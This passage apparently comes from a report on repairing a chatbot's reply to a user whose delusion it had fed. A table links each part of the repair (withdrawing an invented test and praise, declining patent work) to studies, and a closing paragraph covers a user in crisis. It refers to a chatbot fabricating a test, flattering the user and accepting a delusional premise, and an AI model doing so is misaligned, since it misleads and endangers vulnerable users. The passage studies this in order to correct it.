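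| It explains why the method seemed to work | In the fire experiments, another cause helped more than a bare correction | Whether it works for a belief the user helped to build |
| It withdraws the invented test and the praise | The safest models in Nicholls and colleagues' test admitted earlier errors | Any effect on a real user's belief |
| It acknowledges the three weeks | Clinicians advise sympathy without agreement, and a warm tone did not weaken disagreement in Cheng and colleagues' experiment | Whether it helps after long rapport |
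| It offers a test that a friend can run | People relied less on a misleading model once they learned the right answers | Whether the user would run the test and accept the result |
| It declines the patent work and offers another task | Accepting a delusional premise went with fewer referrals in Aquilina and colleagues' test | Whether declining changes belief, or sends the user to another chatbot |

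The reply would need a different order if the user had also written that they hadn't slept for four days and that a software company was watching their house. Clinical advice would be to address the user's fear and lack of sleep first, and to suggest that they call someone they trust or a doctor that day. The chatbot still shouldn't agree that anyone is watching, and should decline to draft the patent application. The explanation about strings could wait until the user had slept.
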